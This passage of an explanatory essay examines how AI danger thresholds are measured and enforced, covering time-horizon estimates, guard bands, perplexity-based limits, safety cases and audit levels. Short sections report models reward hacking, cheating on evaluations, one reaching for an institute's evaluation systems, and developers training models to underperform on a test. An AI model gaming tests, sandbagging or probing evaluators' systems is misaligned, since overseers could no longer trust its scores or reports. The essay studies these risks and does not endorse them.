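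Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the estimate dropped to just over seven hours, almost entirely because of a few tasks on which the model had done very well. METR also tried counting the model as successful on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved on its real performance, the estimate fell to nine hours because the fitted curve became steeper. If a regulator had set a threshold of ten hours, either change would have reversed the verdict. METR notes that most reasonable changes to its analysis keep the estimate within its confidence intervals, but these often extend from half the estimate to double it.

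The choice of unit can make a threshold's verdicts sensitive to small errors, even far from the ceiling. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. With a threshold of 15 minutes, a small error in a model's estimated ability could easily change the verdict.

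METR has been working to extend its measurements to higher levels of capability. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's evidence on how capable public models are at work relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Cost is one reason. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over $1 million.

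Adding harder tasks lets a test measure stronger models, but it doesn't make the test more like real work. By OpenAI's estimate, its agents in October 2026 succeeded alone on only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, although METR had put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, at about 12 hours. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the models, tasks and definitions of success all differ. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives a plausible explanation for part of the gap: tests with automatic scoring favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones. METR also describes its tasks as cleaner than most paid work.

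### How likely danger must be before a developer acts

The developer can't remove all of these errors, so it needs a rule for acting in spite of them. The simplest rule compares the costs of the two mistakes. Let *P* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model is at or above the danger threshold. If the developer adds the safeguards, there is a probability of 1 − *P* that it has raised a false alarm, at a cost of *C*_alarm. If it leaves them out, there is a probability of *P* that it has made a false clearance, at a cost of *C*_clearance. Adding the safeguards has the lower expected cost when

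(1 − *P*) × *C*_alarm < *P* × *C*_clearance

which rearranges to

*P* > *C*_alarm / (*C*_alarm + *C*_clearance)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should act when danger is more likely than not. If a false clearance is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the probability of danger, *P*, is above 1/21, or about 5%. Jiang and Yang give the equivalent rule for approving a factory process.

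To use the rule, the developer has to turn its score into a probability. If the tasks are independent and the developer had no reason beforehand to favour one success rate over another, a score of 43 means there is about an 8% chance that the true rate is 50% or more. That is over 5%, so the developer should add the safeguards even though 43 is below 50. If the tasks come in 20 families of five, the chance is about 21%.

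The developer's expectations also affect the estimate of the true rate. If the model's training and its results on other tests had led the developer to expect a true rate of around 55%, with a standard deviation of five points, a score of 43 would lower the estimate only to about 49%, leaving a 39% probability that the true rate is 50% or more. A developer that expects its new model to be much better than the last one should weigh a surprisingly low score against its other evidence and check whether something went wrong in the test.

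The ratio of the costs is the weakest part of the calculation. A false alarm means delays, engineering work and refusals of legitimate requests, which the developer can roughly price. The cost of a false clearance depends on how likely someone is to misuse the model and how much damage they would do, and nobody has good figures for either. But the developer may not need an exact ratio. At a probability of 8%, the rule favours safeguards whenever a false clearance costs more than about 12 times as much as a false alarm, so someone who puts the ratio at 20 would make the same decision as someone who puts it at 200.

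The rule also treats all false clearances as equally bad. A model with a true rate of 51% is hardly more dangerous than one at 49%, but one at 95% may be far more dangerous. A fuller calculation would treat a false clearance as worse the higher the model's true rate.

### Guard bands

Laboratories that check products against a specification can apply this kind of rule by setting a stricter limit for acceptance. Suppose a metal rod must be no more than 10.00 mm wide, and the instrument's standard error is 0.01 mm. A rod that measures 9.999 mm could easily be too wide, so the laboratory may accept only rods that measure 9.98 mm or less. A rod that measures exactly 9.98 mm has about a 2% chance of being too wide. The gap of 0.02 mm is a guard band. Morehouse's *Decision Rule Guidance* (2024) defines it as the interval between the specification's limit and the laboratory's acceptance limit.

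The main international reference is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), or JCGM 106, from a joint committee of measurement organisations. ISO/IEC published the same guide as *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012). It describes how a laboratory can choose its acceptance limits to balance two risks. The consumer's risk is that the laboratory accepts a bad item (a false clearance), and the producer's risk is that it rejects a good one (a false alarm). UKAS's *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), a guide from Britain's accreditation body, works through examples in which a laboratory passes an item only if the probability of a false acceptance is below a set maximum.

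With a maximum of 5%, independent tasks and no prior expectation, the developer would clear only models that score at most 41, a guard band of nine tasks. If the 100 tasks came in 20 families of five, it would clear only those that score at most 36. With 400 independent tasks, it could clear a model that completed up to 183, or nearly 46%. A test with more independent tasks needs a guard band that is a smaller share of the total.

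The extra caution reduces false clearances but causes more false alarms. With 100 independent tasks and a limit of 41, the developer would falsely clear a 55% model only about 0.3% of the time, down from 13%. But it would add unneeded safeguards to a 45% model about 76% of the time, up from 18%. This tradeoff is worthwhile if a false clearance really is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If false alarms are worse, the guard band can go on the other side of the limit, as when police fine only drivers who are clearly over the speed limit.

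An evaluator can also count the same caution twice. The testing company Kiwa adds no guard band when a standard's limit already has one built in. If the developer picked 50 because it thought models became dangerous at around 60, it should say so, because otherwise an evaluator may add a second margin.

Guard bands work better for rods than for AI models. The guide's procedures are for a single measurable property with "an essentially unique true value", and ISO/IEC give a gauge block, a grocery scale and a blood sample as examples of where they might apply. But a model's success rate depends on its tools, its prompt and how long it may work. A guard band of nine tasks covers only chance variation under one set-up. If the developer thinks a better prompt could add six points, it might lower its limit from 41 to 35, but that adjustment would be based on judgment rather than measurement.

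### What a pass or fail throws away

Although the developer knows its model's score, customers and regulators often learn only that it was "below the threshold", which could mean 12 or 49. Under certain assumptions, we can calculate how much information this loses.

Suppose that scores across many models follow a normal distribution, and that the threshold is *z* standard deviations from the mean. Let *q* be the share of models above it, and *φ*(*z*) the height of the standard normal curve at the threshold. Replace each score with 1 if it is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. The covariance between the standardised scores and these ones and zeros is *φ*(*z*), and the standard deviation of the ones and zeros is √(*q*(1 − *q*)). The correlation between the score and the verdict is therefore

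*φ*(*z*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*))

If the threshold is at the median, the correlation between normally distributed scores and the pass-fail verdict is 0.399/0.5, or 0.80. If the scores and the outcome people care about are jointly normal, the verdict's correlation with the outcome is 0.80 times the score's correlation with it. For example, if a test's scores had a correlation of 0.50 with the harm that people can do with a model, its pass-fail verdicts would have a correlation of only 0.40 with that harm.

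Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated that under typical conditions a researcher who splits a variable at its mean loses as much statistical power as one who throws away 38% of the cases. The loss grows as the split moves away from the mean, so it is larger for danger thresholds, which people usually set at levels few existing models can reach. If only 5% of models are above the threshold, the split multiplies the score's correlation with another variable by 0.47, so a correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.24. These figures assume a normal distribution, which models' real scores may not follow, especially near a test's ceiling, so they are only a guide.

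Information is lost even if the test has no errors. Jané points out in *Artificial Dichotomization* that splitting perfectly reliable scores into two groups introduces measurement error, because it treats different scores as the same. A developer whose last four models scored 12, 25, 38 and 49 would have reported "below the threshold" four times, though anyone who saw the scores would expect the next model to cross it.

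### Whether a yes-or-no decision needs a yes-or-no result

A natural objection is that the developer must eventually use the score to decide whether to give the model the extra safeguards, so the evaluator may as well turn it into a yes or no in the report.

The developer has to make a binary decision, but evaluators can still report the evidence in full. This matters because other people may want to combine the result with other evidence. Suppose two outside evaluators each test the model on 100 new, independent tasks, and both report only that it is below the 50% threshold. Their verdicts would be the same whether both scores were 20 or both were 49. Two scores of 20 would be reassuring, but if both were 49, the model completed 98 of 200 tasks, and without other evidence there is a 39% chance that its true rate is 50% or more.

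Product testers already report more than whether an item is accepted or rejected. Kiwa sorts measurements into four classes according to where they fall relative to the limit and how uncertain they are. It accepts items in two classes and rejects those in the other two, but labels one of the accepted classes "Accepted*". A buyer who needs more certainty can turn those items down.

Evaluators can also keep more information about individual tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", which compares what an AI agent and a person would each have to spend to achieve the same improvement. In its first trial, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, while the older GPT-5 made no real progress. A pass mark of 2% would have failed all three and hidden the differences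 between them. GPT-5's apparent gains turned out to be noise, so graded results need margins of error as much as verdicts do.

The objection is right that a developer with only a list of probabilities could justify whichever decision it preferred. The developer can avoid this by fixing the rule in advance. For example, it could promise to add the safeguards unless the probability that the true rate is 50% or more is below 5%, and to publish the score and the calculation with the verdict. If a model scored 41 on independent tasks, the probability would be about 4%, and the developer would leave the safeguards out. A regulator that considered a false clearance 100 times as bad as a false alarm would want the probability to be below 1%, and could see from the same report that the model did not meet that limit.

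## Incentives a fixed threshold creates, and the alternatives to one

Once the developer has promised safeguards for any model that completes at least half of the 100 tasks, its staff have a reason to prefer a score below 50. The error rates for that threshold are valid only if nobody acts on this preference. People who know a threshold tend to concentrate on cases near it, try to change the score rather than the ability it measures, and choose which results to report.

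### Effort near the threshold

Economists have measured the first of these responses in schools. When officials judge a school by how many pupils pass a test, the school gains nothing by improving a very weak pupil who will still fail, or a strong one who would pass anyway. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, studied this effect in Chicago's public schools after two reforms: a city programme introduced in 1996, and the federal No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect there in 2002. After each reform, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest. Pass marks differed between grades and years, and the pattern of gains suggested that teachers were giving more attention to pupils near the current mark, though the study did not measure teachers' time directly.

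The developer has a similar reason to closely examine scores near 50. Suppose a model scores 52, and the automatic checks have wrongly passed three tasks and wrongly failed three others. The errors cancel out, so 52 is the right total. But if the developer reviews only the successes, it will correctly remove three and report 49, which is too low. A developer can prevent this by deciding before the test to review both successes and failures, whatever the score.

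### Working on the number

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people target it. Developers have a reason to push their scores up on a public leaderboard, but a danger threshold gives them a reason to keep scores down. The developer could train its model to refuse tasks that look like the 100 in the test, or leave similar projects out of the training data. The score might then fall to 43 while the model remained just as good at writing attack software.

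Models can also pass a check without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security startup Gray Swan measured how often this happens across 25 scenarios and found rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and above 10% for several other companies' models. Cheating on four of the developer's 100 tasks could lift a model's score from 47 to 51 and cause a false alarm. Models that recognise a test may also behave differently in it than in ordinary use.

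### Choosing among results

Selection can produce a false clearance even when every run is honest. Take the model that would complete 55% of all tasks like the developer's, which a single test of 100 independent tasks falsely clears 13% of the time. Suppose the developer tries five set-ups, each with a fresh set of 100 tasks, and the model's true success rate is the same in all of them. The chance that at least one set-up clears the model is

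1 − (1 − 0.13)⁵ = 1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50

So a developer that reports only its lowest score will pass this dangerous model about half the time. That chance would be lower if the five set-ups shared the same tasks, because their results would tend to rise and fall together, and higher if some of the prompts were poorly written.

The developer can avoid this by saying in advance how it will combine the runs. Pooling all five gives 500 tasks and cuts the chance of a false clearance to about 1%. Counting only the highest score would make a false clearance very rare, but a model with a true rate of 45% would set off a false alarm about 63% of the time. Pooling makes more sense if the set-ups' scores differ only by luck. If one set-up brings out more of the model's ability, its score is the better guide to what a determined criminal could achieve, and pooling would hide it.

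Either rule works only if outsiders can find out how many tests a developer ran. A developer that ran five and disclosed only one would appear to have followed the rule.

### Hiding the tasks

One defence is to keep the tasks secret, so that nobody can train a model on them or write prompts to suit them. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated how this might affect a whole market. The simulation includes six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, news media and 51 groups of customers. In the main runs, language models play the developers, funders and regulator, making monthly decisions for 40 months.

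In the simulation, each developer's product has a skill level in six areas, such as reasoning, coding and knowledge. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these skills plus some noise, and the simulation publishes each developer's best score so far, because real developers tend to report their best results. A customer group's satisfaction is also a weighted average of the skills, but the weights depend on what the group needs. The researchers tracked the gap between a benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark matched most closely.

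When all 13 benchmarks went from public to hidden, the gap narrowed on ten and widened on three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten main runs. In a second set of 50 runs, in which simple rules replaced the language models, the gap narrowed on nine.

This happened because the hidden versions weighted the skills slightly differently. If a clinical benchmark is 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning, a product that scores 50 for knowledge and 70 for reasoning gets 57 overall. If the hidden version weights the two equally, the score rises to 60, although the product is no more useful to a doctor. In the simulation, developers had put more work into reasoning than knowledge because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded it, so the extra weight on reasoning in the hidden clinical benchmark raised their scores without their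 products being any more useful to doctors.

The researchers also hid the tasks without changing the scoring weights, and the consistent pattern disappeared. In the rule-based runs, the different weights directly accounted for at least 93% of the change in the gaps, while developers' responses to them accounted for very little. The result is therefore less about secrecy than it first appears, and it suggests that hidden tasks may measure something different from the public tasks they replace.

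A simulation like this can show that an effect follows from a set of assumptions and which of them it needs, but not how common the effect is. Dave and colleagues chose the benchmarks' weights themselves and did not test whether any real benchmark behaves this way. When they started the rule-based simulation with a different group of benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps never widened. They call the simulation a way to generate hypotheses, and the developer could check theirs. If it replaced its 100 tasks with secret ones, it could run several old models on both sets and see whether the models ranked in the same order.

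### A proposal to limit AI by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed capability limits for the whole industry, which would give every leading developer a reason to influence its own scores. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the first limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, its average loss over *N* tokens is

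loss = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower is better for both. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half every time would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss of about 0.69.

Developers measure a model's loss after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. On OpenAI's own code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

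A large part of the case for perplexity is that evaluators can't write tasks for an ability nobody has foreseen. Task-based benchmarks also run out of hard tasks, while researchers have tracked perplexity since before GPT-3. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and on what they must achieve before they cross it. For example, they might first have to find a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning.

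On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

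Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. The clearest evidence for the first is a comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises how capable finished models are. The Chinese technology site behind IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures:

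| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The loss does not measure what a model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

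Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, and that omission is large. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit based on loss alone would have reflected almost none of the progress between the two models.

Kaplan's second objection, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that developers could game the limit by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while the model stays as strong, and would lose almost nothing by doing so. Pachocki's essay defends perplexity on the grounds that many teams have worked hard to improve it and that improving it still delivers gains in general intelligence. But those teams were all trying to lower perplexity, so its record so far is weak evidence of how reliable it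 would be if a limit gave them a reason to raise it.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. So the limit might make models less safe even if every company obeyed it.

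Losses are also hard to compare across companies in practice, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. A loss of 0.70 at OpenAI is not equivalent to a loss of 0.70 at Anthropic. To compare them, companies would need a common text that none of their models had seen.

Kaplan's figures are convincing evidence against a limit on loss alone, but OpenAI did not propose one. Pachocki, Altman and Brockman all wanted to combine perplexity with other measurements. Kaplan would add an index of finished models' capabilities, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers people worry about, but an index built from tests depends on elicitation and can run out of hard tasks, two problems that perplexity avoids.

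Loss may still be a better basis for a limit than training compute. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had estimated. A compute threshold at that level would miss most of them, although some were among the world's most capable.

### What a fixed threshold protects

These problems don't justify dropping thresholds and deciding each case on its merits. A developer that decides case by case can also write clumsy prompts, examine only the successes and pick its favourite run. Outsiders would find this harder to detect, because they wouldn't know which result should have counted against release.

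Fixing a threshold in advance commits the developer before anyone knows what it will have to give up to comply. Once a model scores 52, everyone at the company knows that the launch date is at stake and can easily find reasons to think the score overstates the model's ability, some of which may be correct. The AI Security Institute set a long-term goal of defining in advance which evaluation results would count as above a threshold.

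A shared threshold also applies to companies equally, and a company is more willing to be cautious if its rivals must do the same. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, and cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

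Anyone can hold a developer to a fixed threshold. A journalist with no knowledge of software can see that a score of 52 is above a threshold of 50 and ask where the safeguards are. The threshold also helps engineers inside the company who think a model seems dangerous. A chief executive can weigh an engineer's opinion against revenue, but if the engineer can point to a published promise, the chief executive has to keep it or break it in public.

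These benefits depend on how carefully the threshold is written. The limit OpenAI has proposed so far provides none of them, because it has no specific value, no one to check compliance and no penalty. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider how to write a different limit, on the computing power that companies spend making AI more capable. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to avoid it, and that experts would apply in much the same way. Where a boundary is unclear, they would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress.

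The developer could similarly promise to let an outsider choose the tasks, count every run, and treat a refusal as a success if the model completes the task once someone bypasses the refusal. Each addition would close a loophole but make the rule more expensive to apply.

### Ranges and early-warning levels

The alternatives to a single threshold each give up some of these benefits. The simplest is to publish a range, such as 33% to 53% for the model that scored 43%, without committing to a decision rule. Two companies with the same range could then make opposite decisions, and a manager who wants to release the model can point to the lower end. A rule fixed in advance would prevent this, but it would be another threshold.

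An early-warning level is a second, lower threshold that triggers more testing instead of safeguards. Suppose the developer sets one at 35. A model whose true success rate is 50% would score below 35 only about 0.1% of the time if the tasks are independent, or about 4% of the time if they come in 20 families of five like those in the earlier example. A model with a true rate of 30% would set off the warning about 16% of the time, but the developer would only have to do some extra testing.

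The AI Security Institute described a similar system in its early work. Light automated tests took a few days to run. Worrying results led to one or two weeks of testing, some of it done by people, and a large jump in capability led to several weeks of tests by experts. The institute did not know how far it could rely on the light tests to show when the deeper ones were unnecessary, and if a light test misses a dangerous ability, no deeper test follows to look for it.

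Early-warning levels keep most of the benefits of a fixed threshold, since a developer can publish them in advance and every company can use the same ones. People can game them too, but they have less reason to when the penalty is two more weeks of testing. Early-warning levels don't remove the need for a final threshold, because someone still has to decide what to do after the last round of tests.

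### A verdict of "insufficient evidence"

Evaluators could also have a third verdict for results that don't settle the question. Financial auditors, for example, issue a disclaimer of opinion when they can't get enough evidence to judge a company's accounts. The developer might call a model "below" if the probability that its true rate is 50% or more is under 5%, "above" if that probability is over 95%, and "insufficient evidence" otherwise. With 100 independent tasks and no prior expectation, scores up to 41 would be "below" and scores of 59 or more would be "above". The score of 43 would be "insufficient evidence".

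An "insufficient evidence" verdict is only useful if the developer says in advance what follows from it. If that verdict allowed release without safeguards, a developer that suspected its model was dangerous would have a reason to run a test with too few tasks. Suppose a model's true rate is 70%, well into the dangerous range. With 100 tasks, it would get an inconclusive verdict less than 1% of the time. With only 20 tasks, any score from 7 to 13 would be inconclusive, and the model would get such a score about 39% of the time.

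If an inconclusive result requires safeguards until someone produces better evidence, the incentive reverses and the developer has a reason to pay for a good test. OpenAI followed the same rule in its response to Astra in August 2026. With this default, a developer is bound as firmly by the third verdict as by a single threshold, and the system is at least as resistant to pressure. The rule is harder on small companies, which can afford fewer tasks and would get more inconclusive results.

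The verdict would also suit outside evaluators who have only a few days with a model. Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to issue their findings, favourable or not, and to record what they left out and how that limits the conclusion. An evaluator that had no time to try different prompts could then say that it found no dangerous ability but did not look hard enough to rule one out.

### Safety cases

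A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. Engineers use safety cases in safety-critical industries, and some researchers want AI developers to write them before they train or release a model. The developer would start from a claim such as "releasing this model without the extra safeguards will not help criminals do serious damage", break it into parts, and give evidence for each. The score of 43 might support one part, poor results on hacking challenges another, and a system for detecting misuse a third.

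A safety case makes better use of the evidence than a threshold can. A model that scores 60 on ordinary engineering but fails every hacking challenge may be safe to release, and a developer can use a safety case to explain why. The developer can also set out the assumptions that connect a score to a decision, which a bare threshold leaves unstated.

Safety cases lack some of the strengths of fixed thresholds. A developer usually writes a safety case after seeing the results, for a model it already wants to release. Two companies may make such different arguments that nobody can tell which met the higher standard, and parts of each may be confidential. A reviewer has to find any flaws in a long, persuasive document as the launch date approaches, but can easily compare a score of 52 with a threshold.

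Developers can reduce these problems by writing down their main claims before testing, along with the results that would defeat them. For example, a developer could state that its argument fails if any set-up reaches 50 or if the model solves more than a tenth of the hacking challenges. These thresholds inside a safety case restore some of the commitment. Pachocki's essay for OpenAI also calls for shared norms on how to look for weaknesses in the safety cases of new models by the time people first use those models.

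### Grading the audit

All of these methods depend on how much the evaluator could check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by the research institute AVERI, describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can support. The proposal's cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditors rely on | What could still escape them | Rough cost |
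|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests through a programming interface, some internal documents, and largely the company's word | Abilities that take sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months at least | Samples of logs, interviews, and repeats of some internal tests | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
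| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and records, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware, and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and recommended it as a baseline, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two highest levels were not yet feasible.

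The levels grade the depth of the audit, not the model. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor, and an AAL-1 audit could find nothing wrong because it was too shallow to detect most problems. The levels indicate how difficult it would have been for the developer to fake the result or pick a favourable one. They can't replace a threshold, because they don't specify what should follow from any result.

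When auditing the developer that tried five set-ups and reported the lowest score, an AAL-1 auditor would largely have to accept the developer's account of its tests. An AAL-2 auditor would see samples of the testing logs and records of how the company used its computing power, and would repeat some of the tests. Brundage and colleagues say such an audit can catch cherry-picked results, though it could miss the four unreported runs if they were in records it did not sample.

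A threshold shared by several companies should therefore specify the assurance level of the audit as well as the score. Otherwise the public would see the same "below 50" for a company that only reported its own score and for one whose score had been checked for months. Publishing the two together, as in "below 50, at AAL-1", would also make it harder to mistake a high assurance level for a sign that the model is safe.

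Giving auditors more access doesn't make a test valid. Under the proposal, auditors should protect validity and choose their own measures where necessary, but the levels mainly describe time, access and protection against deception. An AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a model completed 43 of 100 tasks, even if those tasks were badly chosen.

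## Who pays for evaluations and why validation studies are hard to fund

Checking whether a test measures what it should takes a separate study, which needs its own funding. Kalkar and colleagues describe how developers usually choose and pay the outsiders who test their models. Governments fund their own institutes, and charities support many of the nonprofits. Kalkar and colleagues propose that dedicated validation institutions check the methods, but these mostly don't exist yet or have no mandate to do so.

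There is a simple economic argument that this arrangement produces too few validation studies:

- A validation study costs money and time.
- Everyone who relies on the test benefits from the study, whether or not they helped pay for it.
- Funders and employers reward new tests and quick results more than checks on old tests.
- An organisation that finds a fault in its own test makes its own work less valuable.

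If all of this is true, every organisation has a reason to leave validation to someone else. Some parts of the argument have better evidence than others.

### What a validation study costs

Some validation is cheap. If the developer pays two engineers $150 an hour each to read all 57 failed submissions, and each engineer spends half an hour per submission, the bill is $8,550. That is about 3% of the $300,000 that even a limited outside audit might cost, and the review could show that the true score is above 50. Finding out whether scores predict real engineering work is much more expensive. The developer would have to give several models real projects, pay people to supervise them, and follow the results for months.

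Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's releases at about two months, so a six-month study would end about three releases after it began. Its findings might still hold for the newer models, but someone would have to check, because models find new ways around tests. According to Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. One ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems.

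Skilled people are also scarce. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. If the same few people build, run and check tests, extra money for one of these jobs may just take them away from another.

### Who gains from a validation study

Economists call something a public good if people can use it without paying and one person's use leaves no less for others. A published validation study fits this description. Let *c* be its cost and *b*ᵢ its value to organisation *i*. The study is worth doing when

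Σᵢ *b*ᵢ > *c*

but no organisation gains from paying for it alone unless its own *b*ᵢ is greater than *c*. For example, if a study costs $200,000 and is worth $50,000 to each of ten evaluators, it creates $500,000 of value, yet each of them would do better to wait for another to pay.

The funding problem goes away when one user has enough at stake. OpenAI paid for the expert review behind SWE-bench Verified, presumably because it wanted a good measure of its own models, and everyone else used the result for free. A large developer can also validate a private test and keep the whole benefit, though regulators and rivals then learn nothing. We should therefore expect validation to be scarcest for public tests with many small users. This is a deduction from theory, since nobody seems to have measured what a validation study is worth to its users.

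### What careers and funders reward

The evidence about careers is mostly testimony. argmin's *Benchmarking Culture*, by a machine-learning researcher with nearly 25 years' experience, describes a field that progresses by demonstration. In this account, a successful paper shows that some method can predict something from data, while a paper saying it can't be done impresses nobody, because someone may soon change the rules slightly and do it.

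A study showing that a benchmark doesn't measure reasoning is also a negative result, though a more durable one, because the benchmark doesn't change. The review by Bean and colleagues found that nearly half of the benchmark papers reported no validation, which fits this account. But some of those papers' researchers may have skipped validation because they didn't know how to do it. And researchers do sometimes study benchmarks critically, as Bean and colleagues did.

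The grantmaker Open Philanthropy held a call for proposals, open until at least April 2025, with expected grants of $0.2 million to $5 million. It wanted harder benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, research on the science of evaluation, and better access for outside evaluators. It required new benchmarks to have construct validity, which it defined as high scores going with high real-world performance and low scores with low performance. Its list of open research questions included how easily a developer could train a model to do worse on a particular test.

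A researcher with a plan for a validation study could therefore have applied, which is some evidence that such work can get funded. But applicants whose tasks did not mirror professional work could justify them with an argument instead of data, and the call does not show how much money went to checking existing tests.

### Who wants to find a fault

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) identifies the blurred line between developing an evaluation and conducting it as one of the main difficulties. The people who know a test best often built it and now run it for others, so they are well placed to find its faults but have the most to lose from doing so.

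Yet some of the most damaging findings about tests have come from the organisations responsible for them. OpenAI withdrew its support from two coding benchmarks after its own audits. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if the cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR published all three figures and, according to Notes from the Circus, said it did not consider any of them a robust measurement.

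These cases show that evaluators don't always hide bad results, but we can't tell from them how often evaluators do, because we only see the faults that someone published. OpenAI and METR may also be unusual, since OpenAI doesn't earn its money from benchmarks and METR depends on a reputation for candour. A company that sells the same test to twenty clients would lose more by finding a fault in it.

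### Public money and missing figures

Taxpayers have long paid for measurement science because its benefits are widely shared, and public institutes do some of this work for AI. NIST's statistical research, for instance, is available to any evaluator. NIST has also outlined a draft for an international standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation, but it did not expect the draft to recommend particular methods because they are changing quickly. It planned to leave further development to the usual process for international standards.

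INESIA, the French public institute, advises evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise to start with the decision their results will inform, according to a summary by UK AISI. On that advice, the developer should read its 57 failures first, because they could change its decision about the safeguards.

All of this evidence concerns evaluation in general. There seems to be no published total for what developers, governments or charities spend on validating tests, or for validation's share of evaluation budgets, so nobody can say whether that share is rising. The argument that it is too low rests on past failures. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 57 percentage points in the eight months before OpenAI reported the benchmark's broken tasks, and an audit by a few engineers would have been useful at the start of that period. I find this argument persuasive for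 the most heavily used public benchmarks, but outsiders can't tell whether it also applies to the private tests on which many safety decisions depend.

### Four days instead of twenty

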